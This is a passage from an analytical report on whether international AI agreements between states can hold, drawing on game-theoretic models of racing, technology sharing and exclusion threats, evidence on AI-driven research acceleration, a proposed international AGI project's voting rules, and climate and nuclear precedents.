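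| Effect of the secret advance | Change in payoff |
|---|---|
| All of the control instead of half | +1.8 |
| Risk of catastrophe rises from 10 to 20 percent | −0.5 |
| Development costs 0.8, compared with 0.2 for pausing | −0.6 |
| Total | +0.7 |

If full control were worth 2 instead of 4, the gain would disappear. Gan chose these values for illustration, but the breakdown suggests that a government has little reason to cheat if it mainly wants safety and prosperity, and a strong reason if it wants to dominate its rival.

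### How sure of winning a defector must be

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out how likely a state must be to win an AI race before it pays to start one. Two powers are keeping to an agreement that is worth 1 to each of them. If one secretly breaks it, the other does the same as soon as it finds out, and they race. Winning is worth W and losing is worth nothing. With probability x, the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If p is the chance that the first to defect would win a race that avoided catastrophe, the agreement is stable when

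W · (1 − x) · p < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider W = 1.5 and x = 10 percent reasonable. With these values, a state would defect only if it thought it had at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Fast detection would keep the defector's chance closer to 50 percent, because its rival could respond before the defector had built much of a lead. However, the threshold changes a lot with the assumptions.

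| Value of winning (W) | Risk of catastrophe (x) | Chance of winning at which defection pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |

Aarne and Petrie chose W = 1.5 as a compromise. W would be near 1 for a state that mostly wants to keep what it has, and between 2 and 10 for a state that always wants more territory and resources. At W = 4, a state with only an even chance of winning would defect, so even instant detection could not preserve the agreement.

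A dangerous enough race would deter both states whatever their chances of winning. The paper puts the cutoff for the risk of catastrophe at x = 1/W, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/W, which is 33 percent when W = 1.5 and 75 percent when W = 4. A state that badly wants to win (a high W) would therefore accept a much greater risk than the paper's cutoff implies.

An existing lead affects whether a state would sign at all. Suppose a leading state thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning. With W = 1.5 and x = 10 percent, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to its rival. The rival would be much better off with the agreement, but the leader would be slightly worse off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rival could offer concessions, and here shared benefits worth 0.08 to the leader would make up the difference. If W were 2, racing would be worth 1.44 to the leader, and the benefits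 would have to add 0.44 to the agreement's value of 1.

In the model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would rather come second than see their country destroyed. If losing were worth 0.5, the 74 percent threshold would fall to 61 percent, and more states would take the gamble.

### Whether a head start grows

A secret head start would do much more to raise a state's chance of winning if the lead grew by itself. This could happen if the state used its better models to speed up AI research and build even better ones.

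Models are getting better at the kind of work that AI research involves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. For mostly software tasks, this length doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, a state six months ahead has models that can do tasks about 3.2 times as long as its rival's models can. The ratio stays at 3.2 as long as both states follow the same trend, so the trend alone is not evidence that leads grow.

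Better evidence comes from inside the companies, and it is mixed. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

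Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would work 35 percent faster. Claude also helps with projects that people lead, so the full speedup could be larger, possibly a doubling.

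In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily. The company attributed one model's unusually strong result to more compute and investment. Its view may be shifting, since in late November one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

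Whether the acceleration continues may depend on chips. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more work adds up to more research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first step but only slightly more confident in the second, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow researchers down. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI improves itself and only compute limits the pace.

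If AI progress is limited by the chips available for experiments, excluding a defector from pooled compute would shrink its head start, provided the pool had supplied a large share of its chips. If better models could make up for missing chips, the defector might keep its lead.

A lead could also become decisive without getting any longer. In the scenario Gan uses, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of machine learning engineers to outperforming human experts in every field. The first half of that progress takes 15 months and the second half takes three. A rival that stayed six months behind on the same path would be less than halfway when the leader finished.

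In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AI's effects will come so quickly. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast, but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI changes the world. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

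METR's own tests partly support this. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is a large part of research, and it is hard to train a model to do it because nobody can quickly check whether the choice was good.

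Extrapolating from the same acceleration, Mowshowitz instead suggests that AI could fully take over its own improvement in less than a year, but acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear.

There is evidence that research has become faster at at least one leading company. The evidence that a few months' lead would let a state dominate its rivals is much weaker, since an army or a power company may take years to make use of a model that took months to build. But governments will act on what they believe, so two governments that both expected a small lead to be decisive would be much harder to keep in an agreement than two that agreed with Kapoor and colleagues, even if that expectation was wrong.

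### A pact in which the leader shares older technology

Aarne and Petrie assume a fixed chance of winning in their model. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper that GovAI published in 2022, derives it from the size of the lead. They named the paper after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not building weapons. They ask when a leader could similarly get a rival to stop competing by sharing technology with it.

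Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader begins G discoveries ahead. In each period, each state chooses whether to do research, which lowers its own payoff by 1. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. An accident lowers both states' payoffs by λ. Whichever state is ahead can then give the other some or all of its extra knowledge.

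A discovery that only the leader has is worth α to it in every later period, while one that both states have is worth α/2 to each. Each discovery beyond the frontier has a probability θ of being *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains τ in every period and the other state loses κ.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader does not share the last discovery before transformative AI. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, the pact ends for good and both go back to racing.

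The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

However, the leader never slows down under this arrangement, whereas most proposals for the United States and China would limit both countries. China would have to stop its own frontier research and accept that the United States would win the AI race. A dependent state would find that much easier to accept, since it was not going to win anyway.

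### Why two steps ahead worked and three did not

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each new discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a sole owner. Winning the race to transformative AI is worth 1 per period, and losing is worth −4. The table shows which states would keep to the pact. It also shows the laggard's chance of winning if both states raced until one reached transformative AI, calculated from the same numbers.

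| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 | 24% | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 3 | 17% | Cooperates | Defects |
| 4 | 12% | Cooperates | Defects |

The laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up when the gap is 1, but when the gap is 2, it would rather have the technology than that chance.

The leader chooses whether to share just after it has made a discovery. Sharing an older discovery lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every later period, or about 9 in total at the model's 5 percent discounting. If it refuses to share, it keeps that advantage and starts the race one step further ahead. From a gap of 2, it would race with a lead of 3 and leave the laggard a 17 percent chance of winning, which the leader finds too risky. From a gap of 3, the laggard's chance would be 12 percent, and the leader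 takes the risk of refusing.

When Stafford and Trager lower the harm from losing from 4 to 1, the leader defects at every gap. The laggard is now willing to stop racing even at a gap of 1, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to make the sacrifice that requires. Higher stakes can therefore make this pact easier to reach, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's model a more valuable victory makes an agreement less stable.

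The models differ because in Stafford and Trager's model, the pact guarantees that the leader wins, so the leader would put that win at risk by defecting. In Aarne and Petrie's model, both states give up the chance to win when they keep to the agreement.

Stafford and Trager use the term *Goldilocks effect* for cases where states can avoid a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. They find this effect when discoveries come quickly, each has only a small chance of being transformative, and the difference between winning and losing is large. Ordinary discoveries must also be valuable enough that a laggard would keep doing research however far behind it was, but not so valuable that the leader would never share them.

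When ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large enough gap between leader and laggard always prevents a race. Stafford and Trager call this the *Hopeless Laggard effect*. A distant laggard may give up research without getting anything in return. If it wants to continue instead, the leader shares technology because it fears the accidents the laggard would cause, even though it no longer fears losing.

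Nobody can translate these gaps directly into months, so the model cannot show whether China's lag of several months is too small for a pact, too large, or in between. It does suggest that if American officials widened the lead before negotiating, China could become more willing to accept a deal and the United States less willing to offer one.

A large lead might still make the United States more willing to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race unless they consider a catastrophe extremely bad. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause because it would probably win anyway, while the laggard races to take advantage of the pause. Stafford and Trager's model misses this reason for restraint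 because it doesn't give the leader the option of slowing down for safety while staying ahead.

### What the leader and the laggard are afraid of

In Stafford and Trager's pact, the laggard complies because it fears losing the shared technology. The leader would lose no technology if the pact ended, but it fears that the laggard would start racing again. If the United States were the leader, China's ability to race could deter it from defecting, and a threat to exclude the United States from shared benefits would add little. A dependent state that cannot build frontier models could not deter the leader by threatening to race.

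The more a laggard depends on the shared benefits, the more exclusion would hurt it and the less able it would be to race alone. Greater dependence gives the laggard a reason to comply, but it also reduces the leader's reason to keep sharing, which is a problem for agreements that rely on exclusion.

The same problem can defeat a deal in which the leader pays the laggard to stop research. The laggard would learn nothing while the leader kept making discoveries, so the gap would grow. With the numbers in the example above, a laggard two steps behind has a 24 percent chance of winning a race, but after five more discoveries by the leader, its chance would be less than 4 percent.

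Suppose the laggard would eventually fall so far behind that it would stop racing. From that point, the leader could stop paying. The laggard would expect this and resume research shortly before. The leader would expect that too and stop paying earlier still. Following this reasoning back to the start, Stafford and Trager find that the states would never make the deal. One large payment in advance would not help, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

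Payments fail in this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last so long that the laggard prefers to keep taking them. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which payments work but sharing technology does not. The advantage of sharing technology is that the laggard keeps up well enough to remain a threat.

Access to a model through an API would probably work more like a payment. Stafford and Trager mention it as another way to compensate a laggard, since it lets a state use a technology without learning how it works. They do not model it separately, but a country that used American models for ten years and did no research of its own would be poorly placed to race if the United States cut off access. Distilling the models would teach it something, so a leader that wanted to reassure a laggard might have to tolerate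 some copying. The laggard would also keep its ability to race if it had chips on its own territory, but not if it only had time on a cluster in the leader's country.

The threat to resume racing works only if the other side believes it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can either keep pace with progress in safety or race ahead of it. If the danger stays below a certain level and each company would rather both kept to the safe pace than both raced, the threat of permanent racing after any violation can keep both at that pace.

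Gan finds that a race can be so dangerous that a threat to join it isn't believable. In the scenario used for Gan's calculations, there would be an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries raced from the start. At that risk, the leader would rather stay paused and let the follower get ahead than join the race, so its threat to race would not deter the follower from cheating. After about six months of safety research during the pause, racing would be safe enough for the threat to be believable. By about ten months, compute would have grown so much that there would be too little time to respond to cheating. The agreement could therefore work for only about four months.

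### When the laggard does research in secret

Stafford and Trager's basic model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. It may win the race if the research goes well, and it falls no further behind if the research goes badly, because the leader keeps sharing. But the laggard cannot use its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research.

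For some values in the model, the laggard would cheat, and the leader would expect this and refuse to share. For others, the laggard would comply even though nobody could inspect it. Cheating is least attractive when accidents are likely or damaging, and when transformative AI is a long way off, because the laggard would have to fund years of research first.

Another extension lets the leader hide its discoveries. The laggard then cannot demand one old discovery for every new one, so the leader shares on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but it may break down if the leader goes so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to share when the next transfer is due. The laggard will not be able to tell whether the leader is cheating or has been unlucky.

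Fudenberg and Koh model companies that see each other's new systems only after a fixed delay. If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race however short the delay is. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace however long the delay is. At risks in between, they can do so only if the delay is below a maximum. With a constant risk and other values taken from one of their examples, raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the maximum delay about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

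A close rival can also turn a secret programme into a lead more quickly. Gan's follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap with a paused leader because it has relied mostly on copying, and has less left to copy as it catches up. A follower that had as much compute as the leader and did all its own research would need only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring Gan's follower.

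This is an argument against giving a close rival a large share of a compute pool. More chips would give China more to lose from exclusion, but they would also help it cheat faster, especially if they were in China.

If two powers are equal, one that secretly advances takes the lead immediately. Whether an agreement can work then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example, if a six-month lead is enough, no monitoring that the two countries would be willing to pay for can support an agreement. If the lead must be 12 months, an agreement can work for about a year.

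### More than two states, more than one finish line, and theft

Stafford and Trager's model has two states, but a leader may have several rivals. An agreement with China would not stop a third state from racing, so the leader might have to share technology with that state too. If states with a discovery split its value equally, sharing with two laggards instead of one would cut the leader's share from half to a third. The leader would then want more in return, although it would also avoid accidents in both laggards' laboratories. Stafford and Trager point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows such a bargain can include many states, but the treaty came after several countries had built nuclear weapons.

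The race in the model ends as soon as one state reaches transformative AI. If each new capability instead gave only a temporary advantage, coming second would be much less harmful. The state that was behind would have less reason to cheat, but the leader would also have less reason to share. In the example where the penalty for losing was only 1, the leader defected at every gap. The pact could fail if AI's effects arrive slowly, though a race would also do less damage in that case.

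Gan's calculations also show that a state can overtake a paused rival and still lose the race. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, which does nothing until the pause ends. The leader still reaches the top level of capability first, less than four months after restarting. The follower would gain from cheating only if it could benefit from its lead while it lasted, perhaps by using the new models to attack the leader's computers or data centres.

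Stafford and Trager also assume that the laggard gains knowledge only through its own research or as a gift. Theft, like other kinds of diffusion, would weaken the threat of exclusion. It would also narrow the gap, and the effect of that depends on how wide the gap was. In their example, narrowing the gap from three discoveries to two would make a pact possible because the leader would start to worry about losing, but narrowing it from two to one would end the pact because the laggard would see a good enough chance of winning.

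## Whether other members would cut off a leading state

A leading state that broke an AI agreement might expect the other members to keep sharing with it. If they cut it off, they would lose its contributions, and it could retaliate. A threat is *credible* if the members who made it would be better off carrying it out than backing down, and a threat to exclude a leading state often isn't credible.

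In the earlier invented example, the leading state faced only a 20 percent chance of exclusion if its defection was detected. Making exclusion certain after detection would raise its expected loss only from 0.1 to 0.5, because the shared benefits were worth little to it, and it would still gain 5 by defecting. The other members' willingness to exclude the leader matters more if the leader gets something it needs from them, such as foreign chips or export markets.

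### When most of the pool comes from one member

Suppose ten countries share research. The leader contributes 6 units a year, the other nine contribute 1 each, and every country can use everything the others contribute.

| Country excluded | Its yearly loss | Yearly loss to each remaining member |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 9 | 6 |
| A smaller member | 14 | 1 |

If the other members cut off the leader, it would lose 9 units and they would lose 54 in total, each keeping only 8 of the 14 units it had been receiving. If a smaller member were excluded, it would lose 14 units and the others would lose 9 in total.

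Compute works a little differently, because two countries cannot use the same chip at once. If a member takes more computing time from a shared pool than it contributes, the others gain by excluding it. The United States would almost certainly contribute more than it took, so excluding it would leave less for everyone else.

The leader could also retaliate outside the pool by restricting chip sales, closing other members' accounts with its companies or raising tariffs. Allies that rely on American military protection would have a further reason to hesitate.

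### A vote the United States could not lose

Other members may not be able to order a leading state's exclusion. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, details one proposed voting system for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. Forethought modelled the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network.

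The United States would hold 52 percent of the project's equity, and votes would be proportional to equity. Eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that had agreed not to train frontier models, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent.

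Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, including how to enforce the agreement, would need two-thirds. Even if every other shareholder voted to punish the United States, they would have only 48 percent of the vote, so the punishment could pass only with American support.

The American position could be stronger still, because companies could buy equity but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only the countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. Under Forethought's summary, major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would stop the United States from passing them alone. The draft treaty text leaves this condition out.

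A rule that a member cannot vote on its own case would remove the American veto. The other members could then punish the United States with 32 of their 48 votes. But half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, more than half of its money would have come from there, and American companies would probably have built its models. Forethought tries to guard against an American takeover by dividing control of the data centres and model weights among the founding members.

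### Why the United States might join anyway

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) mainly proposes giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions and letting the United States run the project day to day. Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

One attraction for the United States is sharing the cost, though it would still spend more than on an ordinary run of its own. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and it wants the project's runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The American share of a run three times as large would be about $1.6 trillion. The extra money would buy a larger lead over countries outside the project.

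The United States could also recruit foreign engineers, who might not want to help it build AGI if that would leave the country wholly dominant. American researchers reluctant to work on a government project might be more willing to join an international one and accept its strict security. Suppliers could give the project priority for advanced chips and promise to expand production.

Other governments could also apply pressure. Forethought suggests they might withhold chipmaking equipment from the United States, sell it to China instead, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project. It admits many of these threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they could lose all their power to whoever builds it first.

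Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, so the founders would lack one of the main chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

Forethought argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would give up so little by joining. That argument is reasonable for joining but weaker for complying, because once the project had built AGI, the United States might gain enormously by taking it over. The same threats would then have to be strong enough to deter a takeover.

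### When a coalition holds together

No court can force a country to keep an international agreement, so each member must find it in its own interest to stay. Barrett modelled such agreements in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Carraro and Siniscalco, in *International Environmental Agreements* (1997), call a coalition *profitable* if every member does better than it would with no cooperation, and *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving while the others stayed. A profitable coalition can still break up if it is not internally stable.

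A worked example from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, shows why. Ten identical countries decide how much to cut pollution. Each one's payoff is

10Q − q²/8,

where Q is the total of all countries' cuts and q is its own. In an AI agreement, the cuts would be restraint in building dangerous systems. A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, which come to 40 units each for every country in the agreement. If a member leaves, the rest therefore cut less, which punishes it mildly.

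| Members before one leaves | Payoff if it stays | Payoff if it leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 0 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 600 |
| 6 | 8,800 | 11,800 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 | 12,600 |

Without an agreement, each of the ten countries gets 3,800. All ten would be far better off in a full agreement, but a country that left it would do better still, so only three would stay.

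Carraro and Siniscalco propose linking a pollution agreement to research cooperation, whose results members can largely keep to themselves. If the research were worth 600 to each member and nothing to outsiders, a fourth country would have no reason to leave. Keeping all ten countries in would take research worth 12,600 to each, 21 times as much, although each member's payoff from the pollution agreement itself is less than four times as large with ten members as with four.

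The calculation assumes that the others would withhold the research. Suppose each country gets its 12,600 in equal parts from its nine partners. If they excluded one country, each of the others would lose 1,400. If the excluded country came back, each would gain 3,400 a year from the larger pollution cuts, which would make up for a year of exclusion in about five months. If it stayed away, they would lose its research and gain nothing.

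Members might sometimes prefer to have fewer partners. Carraro and Siniscalco note that shared research gives countries a competitive advantage, which shrinks as more countries have it. A threat to exclude a country that contributes little is therefore easier to believe, but this adds little credibility to a threat against a leading state.

### The attempt to bring the United States back to Kyoto

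The closest test of this idea on a leading state comes from climate policy. In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States was withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol, which limits industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. *Back to Kyoto?* (Buchner, Carraro and colleagues, 2002) modelled whether the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union could persuade the United States to return by offering it joint research only if it accepted its Kyoto limit.

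Their model divides the world into six regions: these four, China and everyone else. Each region chooses its investment and research spending, and regions without a Kyoto limit also choose how much to cut emissions. Research makes economies more productive and reduces emissions per unit of output. Some knowledge reaches every region, and a parameter β, which Buchner and colleagues varied from 0.1 to 1.5, sets how much extra knowledge research partners get from one another. They also ruled out international emissions trading, which would have made research less valuable and so weakened the threat.

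The table shows payoffs for 1990–2050 when β is 0.66. They measure total consumption, with later consumption counting for less.

| Scenario | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| United States rejects its limit, no joint research | 22.526 | 27.856 |
| United States accepts its limit and joins the research | 22.543 | 27.986 |
| United States rejects its limit but joins the research | 22.637 | 27.976 |
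| United States rejects its limit, others exclude it from research | 22.364 | 27.931 |

If the United States believed the threat of exclusion, it would accept the limit, because being excluded would leave it 0.8 percent worse off. But once it had refused, the European Union would do better to share research with it than to exclude it. The United States could therefore reject the limit and still expect an invitation to the joint research, the outcome it most preferred.

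The United States would accept the limit in return for joint research only when β was 0.66 or higher. Over 1990–2010, all three partners would carry out the threat only when β was 0.2 or 0.66, so both conditions held only at 0.66. Over the longer period, there was no value at which all three would carry it out. Buchner and colleagues explain that the partners valued the joint research more than the American emission cuts, and gained more from the research than the United States did. Because the United States spent heavily on research, its partners would lose a lot by cutting it off.

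The exact thresholds are doubtful. The payoffs from exclusion jump up and down as β rises, which might reflect difficulty in solving the model. The paper also gives two different figures for Japan's payoff from sharing research with an uncooperative United States when β is 0.66. Japan would refuse to exclude the United States under one figure and agree under the other. The result for the European Union is more consistent, since over the longer period exclusion made it worse off at every value of β tested.

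Buchner and colleagues also tried dropping the emission limits and keeping only the joint research. Compared with the situation after the American withdrawal, global emissions were about 13 percent higher in 2010 and nearly 50 percent higher in 2050, partly because the other countries' limits were gone and partly because economies grew faster. An AI agreement could go wrong in a similar way if members kept sharing compute and research with a leader that had abandoned the safety rules.

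### Withholding technology from a small defector

Two years earlier, Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000), in *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, found the same problem in a simpler model. Countries learn cheaper ways to cut emissions as they cut them. If a country leaves the coalition, the others can withhold their technology from it, but it can withhold its own in return. Carrying out the threat always hurts both the country that leaves and the coalition, though it hurts the coalition less if that country is small.

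Tol and colleagues then calculated the threat's effect on a small country facing a coalition with ten times its weight. In their main case, losing the technology cancelled only 0.1 percent of what the country gained by leaving. When they chose values that made the threat stronger, the loss cancelled about 3 percent. Adding other benefits from cutting emissions, such as cleaner air, raised this to as much as 57 percent, but only if those benefits were unrealistically large.

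Losing access to cheaper ways to cut emissions is a weak penalty partly because a country that doesn't care about climate change has little use for them. Withholding shared safety research has the same weakness, since a reckless AI developer may not want it. Withholding chips and frontier models does not, because a defector could use them for almost anything, including the work that the agreement forbids.

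Sharing technology is also less effective at holding larger agreements together. *Technology Spillovers and Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (Nagashima and Dellink, 2007) simulated climate coalitions and found that sharing technology among members helped to stabilise two-party agreements, but could not overcome the stronger temptation to free-ride in larger coalitions.

### Automatic rules

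Tol and colleagues conclude that exclusion should follow a violation automatically, so that members do not have to decide afterwards whether to harm themselves by excluding the violator. Forethought's project could adopt a rule that a violator loses its benefits unless members with two-thirds of the votes agree to restore them. The United States could not then restore its own benefits with 52 percent of the votes, and other members with just over a third could block it.

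Someone would still have to decide that a violation had happened. If the decision took a two-thirds vote, the United States could block it, so members would need to leave the decision to independent inspectors. But the United States might refuse to sign an agreement that gave inspectors this power.

Members could agree to undo even an automatic exclusion. In theory, all ten countries in the pollution example would keep to a full agreement if any violation ended cooperation for ever, provided each valued next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. But FAO points out that everyone would gain by resuming cooperation after a violation. A country that expected this would not take the threat seriously.

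An automatic rule would work better if it took effect before anyone could renegotiate. Members could also make it hard to reverse, for example by requiring every member's parliament to approve a new deal. This would make the threat more credible but mistakes more harmful, because a false accusation could break up the agreement.

### Reputation

Members might exclude a violator to protect their reputation, even if doing so hurts them too. If they let one violator keep its benefits, others might expect the same treatment. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, adds that a country that breaks one treaty may find it harder to join others. Even states that the violation did not harm may punish the violator, because they want countries in general to obey the law.

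The United States could lose more than its share of the AI benefits, because it depends on allies in defence, trade and intelligence. But other countries need the United States in those areas too, and may decide that isolating it would hurt them too much. They might excuse a leading state they cannot replace and still punish a smaller country for the same violation.

A leading state could also protect its reputation by withdrawing openly. As Barrett notes, a country that gives proper notice of withdrawal no longer has to comply with a treaty. Its partners might resent the decision, but they could not accuse it of breaking its word.

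### Smaller penalties

Members could impose penalties short of full exclusion. Barrett argues that small punishments are more credible because they do less harm to the countries that impose them. Members of an AI agreement could, for example, keep using the leading state's models but stop sending it engineers, or withhold its share of a joint project's profits. If the other members controlled the money, keeping that share would make them richer.

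The threat of a limited penalty has worked on the United States before. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and World Trade Organization panels ruled that they violated trade rules. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties hoped to win in the 2004 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to start. Barrett uses the dispute as an example of how a treaty can give members a reason both to punish violations and to comply.

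The European Union responded to American steel tariffs by threatening a penalty that would hurt the president at a bad moment, rather than trying to expel the United States from the trade system. The United States kept the tariffs until the penalty was imminent. A similar delay in an AI agreement might give a leading state enough time to finish the model it was building. That state would also have much more to gain than the United States did from protecting its steel companies, so a penalty on fruit exports would hardly be enough to deter it.

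Some penalties help the countries that impose them. One is the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Barrett considers the ban a credible threat mainly because production could otherwise have moved to those countries. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members implied that they would restrict its trade, and this worked.

AI regulators could face a similar problem. If companies in a defecting country could ignore costly safety rules and sell cheaper services, other governments would have a reason to ban those services to protect their own companies. A threat to ban them would be easier to believe than a threat to give up American research or compute. A ban would still hurt hospitals, banks and other businesses that relied on American models, so governments might limit it to new products or to services they could replace.

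### Where AI differs from climate change

In the climate models, a country that leaves an agreement mostly saves money and does not use the shared technology to dominate the countries that stay. A leading state that defected from an AI agreement might use the technology to dominate the others, and continued sharing could help it do so. The others would then have a reason to exclude it even if that hurt them badly, and the Kyoto modelling leaves this reason out. The reason is strongest for chips, data and engineers that the leader would use in its forbidden project. It is weaker for benefits the leader provides to the others, since refusing to use its models would not slow it down much.

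An AI agreement might also need far fewer members. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that this number depends on the problem, since three countries are too many for some problems and 200 are few enough for others. The chance to renegotiate also weakens an agreement between two countries less than one among three or more. This favours a deal between the United States and China over a large coalition. But if either country left a two-member deal, only one member would remain, so excluding the country that left would amount to ending the agreement.

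Buchner and colleagues compared payoffs over 20 and 60 years, during which research partners could slowly build knowledge. But a government deciding whether to cut off an AI leader might care mostly about the next year. It would lose access to the leader's models at once, while the benefits of enforcing the agreement would come later, if at all. If it believed the leader was months from a decisive advantage, it might feel it had to act, or it might try to stay on good terms with the likely winner.

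Private companies own much of the technology in both fields. Tol and colleagues warned that companies, not governments, hold the patents on cleaner technology. Similarly, a government that voted to exclude the United States would still have to stop its own companies from selling to American AI developers, which are among the largest buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those companies would bear much of the cost of the exclusion, so they would have good reason to lobby against it.

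## What happened when states were cut off from shared technology

Governments have sometimes cut off another country's access to technology despite lobbying by exporters. Much of the evidence on the effects concerns nuclear technology, which the United States has shared, withheld and threatened to withhold since the Second World War. Those threats probably helped keep several dependent states from building nuclear weapons, but more capable states usually built a substitute for what was withheld. Britain took about six years to do so, as did a group of Western European countries. India regained its nuclear trade after 34 years without giving up its weapons.

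### The threats that nobody had to carry out

American sanctions rarely stop a nuclear weapons programme that has already begun. The political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 3 successes in 22 cases, or 14 percent. Matthew Fuhrmann cites this count in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's book on the subject.

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that this low rate leaves out most of the successes. A government that depends on American trade and protection, and expects to lose them if it starts a nuclear weapons programme, does not start one, so the United States never has to impose sanctions. The governments that start one anyway mostly have little American trade or protection to lose, and sanctions on them fail.

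Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons, and 15 of them depend on the United States. If the threat of sanctions deters those 15 and the other five go ahead despite being sanctioned, the sanctions that the United States imposes have a success rate of zero, even though the threat prevented three-quarters of the programmes.

Miller tested the argument using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The test relies on a change in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws committing the United States to punish countries for certain steps towards nuclear weapons. Before that, a government could reasonably hope to escape punishment. If the threat works, dependence on the United States should do more to deter countries from seeking nuclear weapons after the change than before it.

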